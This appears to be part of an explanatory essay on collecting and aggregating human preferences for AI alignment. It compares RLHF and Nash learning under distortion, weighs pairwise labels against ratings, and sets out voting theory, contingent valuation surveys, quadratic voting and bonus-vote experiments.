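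This guarantee covers the average over the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups, so a model could meet it while serving one group badly. The paper asks whether a system that knows something about its users, such as their settings or custom instructions, could offer the same guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Nash learning also settles some disagreements at random, so two people who ask the same question may get answers that favour different sides.

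### When RLHF is nearly as good

The most alarming result in Gölz and colleagues is that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with c when training includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as it normally does. Their proof uses three responses, and a version with c set to 10 shows what has to go wrong for the distortion to grow this way.

| | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
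|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is by far the best response, but the starting model almost never produces it, and training cannot change the model enough to fix that. This leaves a choice between A, with an average value of 0.1, and B, with an average value of 0.0002. Both nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because a few people value it highly. If almost all the training comparisons involve C, B therefore scores higher than A, and RLHF selects B even though A's average value is 500 times higher.

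The example needs two extreme conditions. C must appear in the training comparisons at least 21,000 times as often as A or B, and the starting model must produce C so rarely that training cannot make use of it. Suppose the starting model wrote C once in a million responses and otherwise split evenly between A and B. If the limit on training were loose enough to let the model switch entirely to A or B, it would also let the model raise C's share to about 7%. RLHF would do so, and would achieve almost nine tenths of the best possible average value.

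In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this kind of mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards to keep them within bounds. In a representative case, its distortion is proportional to c × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the mismatch between the training comparisons and the starting model, measured as the log of the ratio of a response's probabilities in the two. A response that is a thousand times as common in one as in the other has a log ratio of 6.9. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, there is no mismatch, and distortion grows only in proportion to c. That is the best possible rate, although the constant may be higher than Nash learning's.

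The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and explicitly left open what happens without one, a question Oko and colleagues answered. The two groups differ on how much the worst case should worry a developer. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree, and the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That is a fair reading for a developer who collects fresh comparisons of the starting model's own responses. A developer who reuses an old dataset of other models' responses has less protection, whereas Nash learning's guarantee does not depend on the mismatch. Neither paper measures the loss in a deployed system. Even under the better guarantee, a model may deliver only a fifth of the best average value when c is 10, so the case for RLHF depends partly on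 the loss being smaller in real populations than in the worst one.

### Asking each annotator twice

Asking the same people twice can show whether an even split comes from indifference or disagreement, which single answers cannot show even from thousands of people. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between responses A and B, and the developer asks each of them again some time later. If everyone is indifferent and guesses, each person's two answers match half the time. If half the annotators favour A by 2.2 and half favour B by 2.2, each person picks her favourite 90% of the time, and her two answers match 82% of the time.

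Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous binary labels identify only the overall balance between two responses. Repeated labels from the same annotators also show how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference that fits either answer. The paper confirms the theory on synthetic data, which cannot show how real annotators respond when asked the same question again.

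Asking people the same question twice still doesn't reveal which response has the higher average value. In the example where one third of annotators favour A by 4 and two thirds favour B by 1.05, each person's two answers match 73% of the time. If one third favoured B by 4 and the rest favoured A by 1.05, the votes would still split 50–50 and the answers would match 73% of the time, but B rather than A would have the higher average value. Asking a third time could distinguish the two populations. In the first, 33% of people would pick A every time and 27% would pick B every time, and in the second these figures would be reversed.

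Asking different questions can reveal more than repeating the same ones if people's tastes have a simple structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that a response's value to a person is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality, with weights that vary from person to person. They prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population. A developer could then choose a response by its average value, by how evenly that value is spread across people, or by almost any other standard.

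More surprisingly, they prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. The proof relies on two further assumptions, which rule out the example of identical votes. The first is that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more than anybody else in total. Someone with a mild preference about formality must then care more about something else, and other questions will show it. The second is that the developer can create a comparison that tests any combination of features. The average of the directions in which people say yes, taken over all such questions, then points towards the average person's weights.

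The first assumption is the harder one to accept because, like Whitfill and Slocum's method of rescaling annotators' stated values, it gives no extra influence to someone who simply cares more. Even under this assumption, one comparison per person cannot measure inequality. If half the population's weights are the exact opposite of the other half's, every question splits 50–50, whatever they disagree about. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) also finds that binary comparisons are too limited when annotators' preferences differ in ways the developer cannot see.

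Many developers may not need to ask extra questions, because an annotator usually labels more than one pair. Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically don't record who gave which label, but an anonymous code for each annotator would preserve that link. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same person allows an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. An exact correction is much harder. Even if every type of annotator labels every pair, a method that trains the language model directly is guaranteed to reach the right answer only if it uses just the pairs on which all types agree. To use the other pairs, a developer has to train separate reward models for different types of people.

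### Choosing the best of three

Another way to learn more from each person is to show them three replies and ask which is best. Suppose two formal replies and one casual reply each win half of their comparisons against the others. How much a person likes one reply might be unrelated to how much they like the others, or each person might like the two formal replies almost equally. Pairwise labels are the same in both cases, but choices among all three differ. In the first case, each reply wins a third of the time. In the second, the casual reply wins half the time and the formal replies share the other half.

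In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds generally when people's values for three or more responses follow a joint normal distribution. For any such population, infinitely many others would produce the same pairwise labels. Asking people to pick the best of three responses identifies a single population, up to the zero point and unit of the scale. Knowing how tastes are correlated would help a chatbot infer from a user's past choices what else she is likely to want, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better personalisation on several real datasets.

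The result depends on the normal distribution, which cannot represent a population split into two sharply opposed camps. It also assumes that a third response never changes how much a person values the other two. If the third response acts as a decoy, its influence will look like a pattern in people's tastes.

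## What two-option questions do well

A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie about which one they prefer, and it treats all voters equally and both options equally. Adding a third option can reveal more about people's preferences, but it can also give them a reason to hide those preferences when their answers decide the outcome.

### Majority rule and May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule meets four conditions for deciding between two options. The rule must produce a result, which may be a tie, from any set of votes. Swapping two voters' ballots must not change the result. If every voter changes sides, the result must reverse. If A is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards A, A must win.

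In the proof, only the number of votes on each side matters, because swapping ballots between voters makes no difference. If 50 people vote for A and 50 for B, and everyone changes sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But the result must also reverse, because the rule treats both options the same way, so it must be a tie. If one voter then moves from B to A, A must win, and it must keep winning as more voters follow. A rule that requires 60% support for any change doesn't meet the conditions, because it treats the two options differently.

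May considered only rules that use the direction of each vote. The earlier example, in which a proposal passes by 60 to 40 and lowers total welfare by 340 units, meets all four conditions. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for majority rule once people have given yes-or-no answers, but not for asking them yes-or-no questions.

### Why a third option gives people a reason to lie

A voter choosing between two options never gains by voting for the one she likes less, whatever she expects other people to do. Her vote can change the result only when the other votes are almost evenly split, and in that case a vote for that option can only help it win.

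With three options, she sometimes can. Suppose nine members of a parliament use the alternative vote, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves those votes to the next choice.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Remain | Deal | No deal |
| 3 | No deal | Deal | Remain |
| 2 | Deal | Remain | No deal |

If all nine members vote honestly, the deal drops out and remaining wins by six to three. But suppose one of the three members who want no deal puts the deal first instead, because she likes remaining least. No deal now has only two first choices and drops out, and the deal beats remaining by five to four.

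No other voting rule removes this problem completely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that always pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, who always gets her favourite of the possible winners, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Gibbard's version also covers ballots on which voters give scores, grades or sums of money. The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot, and the member in the example had to know how the other eight would vote.

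Using chance helps only in a limited way. If a voting rule uses chance and voters can never gain by lying, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter or allows only two options to win. For example, a parliament could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, but the draw might leave out an option that everyone prefers.

Truthful voting is also possible when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose five drivers want speed limits of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 km/h, each prefers limits closer to her own ideal, and the town adopts the middle figure, 110. The driver who wants 120 cannot raise the limit by exaggerating. Asking for 200 would leave the middle figure at 110, and asking for less than 110 would lower it. People can therefore have good reason to answer some richer questions honestly, although this one doesn't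 record how much each driver cares. Majority votes between pairs of limits would also pick 110. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that wherever preferences are limited enough for some voting rule to resist lying and meet several standard conditions of fairness and consistency, majority rule is the only one that does.

### Why open questions invite exaggeration

The panel that proposed a "would not vote" option after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on whether surveys could measure the value of environmental damage reliably enough for legal claims. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) recommended asking people how they would vote on a policy at a stated price. Americans sometimes vote on taxes for public projects but rarely have to put a dollar figure on a public good, so the panel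 expected answers to an open question to depend too much on trivial details of the survey.

Arrow and colleagues also thought that open questions invite overstatement, because naming a large sum is "a costless way to make a point." When the survey instead states a price and asks whether respondents would pay it, they have no strategic reason to answer untruthfully. But Arrow and colleagues listed other reasons for misleading answers: a respondent might say yes to please the interviewer, or no because she thinks the oil industry should pay.

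An open question can encourage people to overstate or understate their values, depending on how they expect the government to use the answers. Suppose it will carry out the wetlands project if the average stated value is above $20, and will then charge everyone $20. A resident who values the project at $30 does best to name the highest believable figure, while one who values it at $10 does best to say zero. If the government instead charged each person the amount they stated, both would have a reason to understate. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that many people answer open questions with either zero or an unrealistically high figure. In the survey on the Norfolk Broads, the open question produced a lower average than the yes-or-no question. This evidence supports the panel's claim that such answers are unreliable better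 than its expectation that they would be too high.

Ratings have the same weakness when they are used to decide something. Suppose six people honestly rate A 20 points above B, while two people who slightly prefer B rate it 100 and A zero. B wins by 200 points to 120. If all eight exaggerated fully, A would win by 600 to 200, and the ratings would contain no more information than a six-to-two majority vote. A yes-or-no ballot stops the two exaggerators from gaining extra influence, but it also ignores real differences in how much people care.

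### What makes a yes-or-no answer truthful

A two-option survey question encourages honesty only under certain conditions. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, used standard economic theory to predict how rational people would answer. The respondent must believe that her answer might influence a decision she cares about, which makes the question consequential. She must also be required to pay if the policy goes ahead.

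Compulsory payment matters because a yes to a voluntary appeal commits nobody to anything. A respondent might say yes to encourage a charity to start raising money, and then leave the giving to others. Carson and Groves's later commentary, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (2010), points out that the survey would then overstate the project's value while the donations understated it, so the gap between them would not measure the survey's error. Despite this, 22% of the 51 articles that Whitehead and colleagues analysed used questions about donations or other voluntary payments.

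The answer must also have no effect on any other offer. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a vote on school funding in which the district can return with a smaller request if the first one fails. Suppose a voter wants to spend $12 million, current spending is $10 million, and the ballot proposes $15 million. She may vote no even if she prefers $15 million to $10 million, because she expects a better proposal next time. Dutch voters who opposed the 2018 surveillance law hoping to get it amended were in a similar position.

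### Testing the theory with baseball tickets

Carson and colleagues tested these ideas at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, in 2001. They offered groups of visitors ticket stubs from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. If more than half of a group voted yes, everyone in it would pay $10 and receive a stub. In some groups, the researchers would roll a die after a yes vote to determine whether the result counted. In others, a yes vote guaranteed everyone a stub, and the roll determined only whether they had to pay for it.

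| What a majority for yes would lead to | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| An 80% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
| A 50% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| A 20% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing, because the vote is hypothetical | 58 | 60.3% |
| A stub for everyone, with an 80% chance of having to pay | 55 | 58.2% |
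| A stub for everyone, with a 20% chance of having to pay | 49 | 71.4% |

The theory predicts that the chance of a vote counting will not change how people answer, as long as it is above zero, because a voter's answer affects her only if it counts. Support was similar across the four groups whose votes could count, at 45% overall, and significantly higher in the hypothetical vote. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) concludes that experiments with purely hypothetical questions say little about surveys that might influence policy.

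The jump to 60% is reasonable evidence that people answer differently when nothing depends on the vote. The evidence that a small chance works as well as certainty is weaker, because the experiment used groups of about 50 people and could easily have missed a 10-point difference. Someone who values a stub at $5 can honestly support getting one for a 20% chance of paying $10, so the last two results may not show that people misrepresent their preferences when it benefits them, as Carson and colleagues suggest.

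Comparing survey answers with a real referendum is a more direct check. Carson and Groves describe a Rhode Island survey about a water supply project, conducted before the public voted on it. At the referendum's price of $250, 48% of respondents supported the project, compared with 46% of voters. The NOAA panel had asked for this kind of test. The survey did well, but the issue was local and familiar, and people knew they might vote on it.

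In their 2017 guidance, Johnston and colleagues recommend that surveys valuing a public good use formats that give people a reason to answer truthfully, and they call a single binary choice question the most straightforward of these. They also recommend a realistic, binding way of paying and a clear link between the answers and the decision, and they say researchers who choose another format should explain why. But truthfulness is only one of their criteria. Two options may be a poor match for decisions such as where to go fishing, when people normally choose among several places. Carson and Groves themselves say that a single yes-or-no question is not always best, because it provides so little information that it needs a large sample.

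### Whether comparing is easier than scoring

AI developers usually defend pairwise labels by saying that people find it easier to compare two responses than to score them. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave this reason in 2017, in an influential early experiment on learning from human preferences. People watched pairs of clips of simulated robots or video games, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers reported that people found comparing easier than scoring in some settings, and that contractors typically answered in three to five seconds.

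The researchers also tested both kinds of data without human error, using the simulations' true scores. Comparisons worked much better than scores for training the robots, but neither was consistently better for the games. Part of the advantage of comparisons therefore came from how the system learned, since the robots' scores varied widely in size and were hard to predict.

In 2014, Nihar Shah and colleagues studied when it is better to ask people to compare two items than to score each one. If people judged equally well in both formats, scores would always be at least as good, because a researcher can turn any two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. But in a variety of tasks on a crowdsourcing site, Shah and colleagues found that direct comparisons usually contained less error than scores and took less time, although each provided less information. They concluded that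 comparisons give better estimates only when their errors are small enough to make up for the lost information.

If errors follow a normal distribution and the developer knows their typical size, we can calculate when one comparison is more informative than two scores. For two responses of nearly equal quality, the typical error in the comparison must be less than about 80% of the typical error in the difference between the scores. If the annotator can make two comparisons in the time it takes to give two scores, the limit rises to about 113%. For a pair in which the better response wins 98% of comparisons, the limit for a single comparison falls to about 35%, because the result is so predictable.

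Comparisons have a clearer advantage over scores when different people would otherwise score different responses. A generous annotator may give an average response 8 out of 10, while a strict one gives a better response 6. If each annotator compares both responses, her generosity or strictness doesn't affect which one she prefers. It also cancels out if she scores both, so a developer could get the same benefit from scores by using only the differences between scores from the same annotator.

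### Agreement and time in practice

Annotators often disagree even about comparisons. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. As mentioned earlier, annotators repeated their own choices 68% of the time, which is the rate we would see if each person picked her favourite response 80% of the time and the other response 20% of the time.

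These figures do not show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, because binary answers tend to agree more often by chance. Two people guessing would agree 50% of the time on a two-option question but only 14% of the time on a seven-point scale. A fairer test converts the ratings into choices first. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the converted ratings agreed with comparisons about as often as different people's comparisons agreed with each other, so the ratings were probably not much less reliable.

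The time saved also depends on the task. Christiano's contractors could watch two clips in a few seconds, but someone reading at 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read two 600-word responses. She has to read both whether she compares or scores them, so deciding faster at the end saves little time.

Ranking several responses together can take much less reading than comparing them in pairs. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons after nine readings, while asking about each pair separately could take 72. Questions with more than two options may therefore be the most efficient way to collect comparisons, although each choice may then depend on the other responses in the list.

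### Two-option questions and two-option decisions

The guarantee that nobody gains by lying applies to decisions with two possible outcomes, but a developer combines each pairwise preference label with many others to score a large number of responses. An annotator who cared about the result could therefore gain by marking a rival to her favourite as worse than she thinks it is, as in the earlier example of Borda scores. Gibbard's theorem still applies when answers to two-option questions are used to choose among many options.

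Most annotators have little reason to answer strategically. One label among hundreds of thousands hardly changes the model, and the annotator may never see that prompt again. Carson and Groves's theory doesn't predict how people answer when the outcome doesn't affect them. Annotators' pay is more likely to influence their answers. If the developer pays per label, they gain by working quickly, and if it rewards agreement with other annotators, they gain by guessing what the others will say. Both incentives exist with ratings too, so a developer who switches from two-option questions to ratings loses little protection against strategic answers. The risk of strategic answers is greater on a public ranking of AI models, where a company could organise votes for its own model.

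In a referendum, the losing side also has to accept the result. When each person has one equal vote, voters can understand the rule in advance, anyone can check the count, and no official has to judge whose feelings are strongest. These are good reasons to use that rule even if it reduces welfare somewhat, provided the ballot makes clear what each answer will lead to. They do not apply to an economist estimating what wetlands are worth or a developer measuring how much better one response is than another, because neither needs to give every answer the same weight.

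## Ratings, vote budgets and willingness to pay

To learn how strongly people feel, a researcher can ask them to rate each option on a scale or state the most they would pay for it. She can also give them a limited number of votes to spread over several issues, or one extra vote for the issue they care about most. Each method collects cardinal information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, and each requires an assumption about when two people's answers mean the same thing.

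### Ratings and what the points mean

Survey researchers usually measure strength of opinion with a Likert item, which has an ordered scale such as "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour". An answer on a seven-point scale can carry up to 2.8 bits, but it carries much less when most people choose the same end of the scale. If 70% of respondents choose "strongly favour" and the rest spread evenly over the other six points, each answer carries about 1.7 bits. That 70% may include both people who would march for the policy and people who just like the idea.

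People also use the same scale differently. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) imagine two conference paper reviewers. One reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the other's 0.1, but her 0.3 means the same as his 0.9. Subtracting each reviewer's average score would correct for general strictness or generosity, but not for a difference like this. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a machine learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting scores for each reviewer and "generally found it significantly harmful."

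Many researchers concluded that the only useful information in such scores is the order in which each reviewer puts the items. Wang and Shah proved them wrong with an extreme case, in which two reviewers score one item each and chance decides who gets which. Neither reviewer has compared anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess, and is right half the time. Their method picks the item with the higher score with probability

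½ × (1 + g / (1 + g)),

where g is the gap between the two scores, and otherwise picks the other item.

Suppose response A deserves 6 out of 10 and response B deserves 4, but one reviewer adds 3 points to everything. If the generous reviewer gets A, the scores are 9 and 4, and the method picks A 92% of the time. If she gets B, the scores are 6 and 7, and the method picks A 25% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, it is right 58% of the time, whereas always picking the higher score would be right half the time. The method works because it favours the higher score more strongly when the gap is larger, and the gap is 5 points when the generous reviewer has the better response but only 1 point when she has the worse one. Wang and Shah prove that the method beats guessing for any two reviewers, as long as each gives better items higher scores.

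Comparing average or median scores has no such guarantee, however many reviewers there are. But the randomised method does worse than comparing scores when reviewers are well calibrated. If neither reviewer in the example were generous, the higher score would always identify the better response, while the randomised method would pick it only 83% of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful for proving that badly calibrated ratings contain information rankings lack than for choosing between responses. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

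### Rating and comparing the same responses

Developers can also collect ratings and comparisons together. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses to the same prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. The annotators then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but not declare a tie.

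The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90. This agreement is far closer than Bansal and colleagues found, probably because annotators saw both responses together when giving ratings and preferences. Even so, the five-point scale was too coarse to separate many pairs of similar responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

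Annotators agreed only moderately about the direction and strength of their preferences, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The figure rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers to each task and dropped tasks where even those differed widely or where there was no overall preference. Removing disagreement automatically raises agreement, so the higher figure is little evidence of how reliable the original judgements were.

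Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the different kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Which response was better | 91.5 |
| Which was better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then which was better | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then which was better and by how much | 93.7 |

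To use preference strength, the developers multiplied the loss on each label by one, two or three, so that one "much better" label counted as much as three "slightly better" labels. Another method required a wider gap between the scores when the preference was stronger. Without the ratings, this second method scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. The benefit of asking how strong a preference was therefore depended on how the developers used the answer.

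When the researchers trained a language model directly on the comparisons, adding the strength of preference made almost no difference, with scores of 52.6 to 52.9 on a benchmark of hard prompts. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. Models trained with two different algorithms but the same reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0 on the same benchmark.

A slightly adjusted version of the combined reward model led RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 94.1. A harder version of the benchmark came out in 2025, and NVIDIA has since turned mainly to automatic checks. The experiment is still useful because it compared ratings and preferences on the same responses.

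### Spending 100 credits

A respondent who rates issues one at a time can call all of them extremely important. A vote budget prevents this. In quadratic voting, casting n votes on one issue uses n² credits, so each further vote uses more credits than the last. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposed the method for political decisions, to give weight to strong preferences and prevent a tyranny of the majority.

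Suppose a resident has 100 credits to spend on four local proposals.

| Proposal | Value to her of winning | Votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Schools | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Parks | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Parking | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Her votes match her values, and she cannot do better by spending her credits differently. Her eighth vote on housing cost 15 credits. If she gave it up, she could buy a fifth vote on schools for 9 credits and a third on parking for 5. But a vote on housing is worth 8 to her, and the other two together are worth only 6. If every vote cost one credit instead, she would put all 100 on housing, and her ballot would not show how she ranked the other issues.

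This assumes that one more vote is equally likely to change the result on every proposal. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, show that voters then do best by casting votes in proportion to their values, but add that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. If everyone knew that the housing proposal would pass easily, the resident would do better spending her credits on closer contests, and her votes would understate how much she cares about housing.

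Vote budgets also make it hard to compare how much different people care. Someone who cares only about housing can buy ten votes on it, while someone who cares just as much about housing, and equally about the other three proposals, can buy only five on each. A neighbour who cares ten times as much as the resident about all four would fill in the same ballot as she did.

### Which answers predict behaviour

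Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether a vote budget measures strength of opinion better than a rating. In October 2018, they asked 3,551 American adults about ten policies, including gun control, a wall on the Mexican border, a $15 minimum wage and a near-total ban on abortion. They assigned each person at random to one of three formats:

- Likert items, on which people said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a little, moderately or a great deal.
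- Likert items plus a five-point question about how important the issue was to them personally. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- Quadratic voting, with 100 credits to buy votes for or against the ten policies.

The researchers then looked at what people did when acting on an opinion cost them money. Respondents learned that 40 of them would win $100, and each decided how much of the prize to give, if they won, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers later found that tax rules prevented them from passing on the donations, but respondents did not know this when they chose.

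Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents did two more tasks. In the first, they could write comments for the US Senate about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters they typed. In the second, they decided how much money to give another participant, a political independent. After learning that this person had supported a group in favour of immigration and another against gun control, they could raise or cut the gift.

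In each task, the researchers estimated how much behaviour differed between people at opposite ends of a scale, or between those with the weakest and strongest opinions. For donations on gun control, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic voting than with Likert items. The advantage was statistically significant for both kinds of donation. In the later tasks, the estimates for quadratic voting were at least twice those for Likert items, though less precise because the sample was smaller. Adding the importance question to Likert items raised the estimates in these tasks by half at most, and the gain was not statistically significant on any of the six measures. But the later tasks did not establish that quadratic voting was better than Likert items with the importance question.

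This is good evidence that quadratic votes contain information about how much people care, since they predicted behaviour that took effort or money months later. But comparing slopes probably exaggerates their advantage over Likert items. Many people chose "a great deal" on the Likert scale, but few bought seven votes on anything, so the ends of the quadratic scale contained a smaller and more committed group. If answers in one format were half as spread out as in another, a slope twice as steep would give the same correlation with behaviour. Cavaillé and colleagues report that the noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

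The extra detail can still change a study's conclusions. Almost everyone who answered on the Likert scale strongly favoured requiring employers to pay men and women equally for the same work, so the answers showed little about who had a stake in the policy. With quadratic voting, the share of respondents who were women rose steadily with the number of votes cast in favour. People who had or planned to have young children likewise cast more votes for parental leave. A researcher who used only Likert items might have concluded that self-interest hardly affects opinions on these policies.

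Quadratic voting took more effort. People spent about as long on its questions as on the Likert items with the importance question, but they also had to watch a 90-second video. About 6% of the quadratic voting group dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups, and the researchers lost 10% of its data overall, compared with 4% for the others. The researchers found no sign that the people who dropped out differed in party or ideology, and they cite an earlier study in which quadratic voting did not increase dropout.

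How people vote on one issue also depends on which other issues share the budget. Adding a wealth tax to the list could reduce the votes for gun control without changing anyone's opinion of guns. Because no group had a budget in which every vote used the same amount, we can't tell from the experiment whether the quadratic rule helped or whether weighing ten issues against one another was enough. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that Likert items with an importance question may be good enough for less politicised issues, where people's answers bunch less at the ends of the scale.

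### One bonus vote

Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, suggest a simpler scheme that leaves the yes-or-no ballot almost unchanged. Voters would get one regular vote on each proposal, plus a single bonus vote to add to any proposal they choose.

In the earlier example, 60 people gained 1 unit each from a proposal and 40 lost 10 units each. Suppose the proposal appears on a ballot with three others. The opponents all use their bonus votes on it, which gives them 80 votes. If the supporters spread theirs evenly over the four proposals, 15 go to this one, which gives them 75 votes. The proposal fails, which avoids a net loss of 340 units. If more than 20 supporters had cared enough to use their bonus votes on it, it would have passed.

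A bonus vote should not count for too much, because it makes results on the other proposals less predictable. In Casella and Gelman's first model, each voter is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, and strength of feeling is spread evenly from zero to a maximum. Under these assumptions, the bonus vote should count the same as a regular vote. With five proposals, if it counted for more than three regular votes, voters would be worse off on average than under majority rule. The gain is greatest with three proposals, when bonus votes improve on random decisions by 6% more than majority voting does.

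In this model both sides feel equally strongly on average, so the absolute gain per voter shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The gain need not shrink when one side cares more than the other, as in the example. If the share of supporters is uncertain, a bonus vote of any weight raises expected welfare, but only if larger majorities do not tend to feel more strongly.

Voters do not need to work this out. The bonus vote is a special case of storable votes, in which people divide a stock of votes among several decisions. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people in a laboratory cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. The participants did not follow the theoretically best strategy, but the group did almost as well as if they had.

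### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both schemes on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions covered bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants voted on each, then divided 100 points among the four by importance.

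The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a bonus vote or a simplified form of quadratic voting. In the simplified form, people chose between four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 and one with a weight of 2. These weights are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that four credits would buy under the exact rule. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

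Most people used the schemes sensibly, though not perfectly. Of those with a bonus vote, 74% used it on the proposition they had given the most points. Under quadratic voting, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24% of them.

Neither scheme changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group of participants and reran the votes. They measured success by the points on the winning side, on a scale where coin tosses would score 0% and the best possible outcome would score 100%. When they pooled the two groups and used several models of how people vote, majority voting averaged 89%, bonus votes 94% and quadratic votes 97%. These differences were not statistically significant.

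When the simulations used people's actual choices, many samples had at least one minority victory that lowered total welfare. The net effect was a loss in 28% of the samples where bonus votes produced a minority victory and in 36% of those where quadratic votes did. The immigration proposition was both the most important to participants and the closest, with majority votes of 129 to 125 in one group and 136 to 130 in the other, so a few poorly allocated votes could produce the outcome with lower total welfare.

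The study therefore gives modest support to both schemes. Majority voting already did well on these propositions, which left little room for improvement. The study's measure of success also shared the schemes' assumption that everyone's preferences should carry the same total weight. Each person had 100 points, so someone who cared deeply about all four propositions counted no more than someone who hardly cared about any.

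### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum, whose theorem shows that ordinal labels are not always enough to identify the best model, collected stated prices for AI responses. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs. For each pair, they chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response, although nobody appears to have timed them systematically.

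The training target for the gap between the two scores is then the stated price. If an annotator would pay $3 for one improvement and 10 cents for another, the first target is 30 times as large as the second. In one pair with a high price, the better response listed common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low price, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

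A model trained on prices predicted the prices of new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response was better, so the prices were not just noise. But the second model had never seen a price, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the prices measured what annotators cared about. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the prices do not follow a logistic distribution. That argument fails because the model's logistic assumption is about errors in judging a pair, not about how the gaps between responses vary across pairs.

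Their most direct test asked annotators to choose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on ordinary labels. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on prices matched the annotator's choice in 92% of them. This supports the theorem's practical point that knowing the size of each improvement helps when improvements conflict. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

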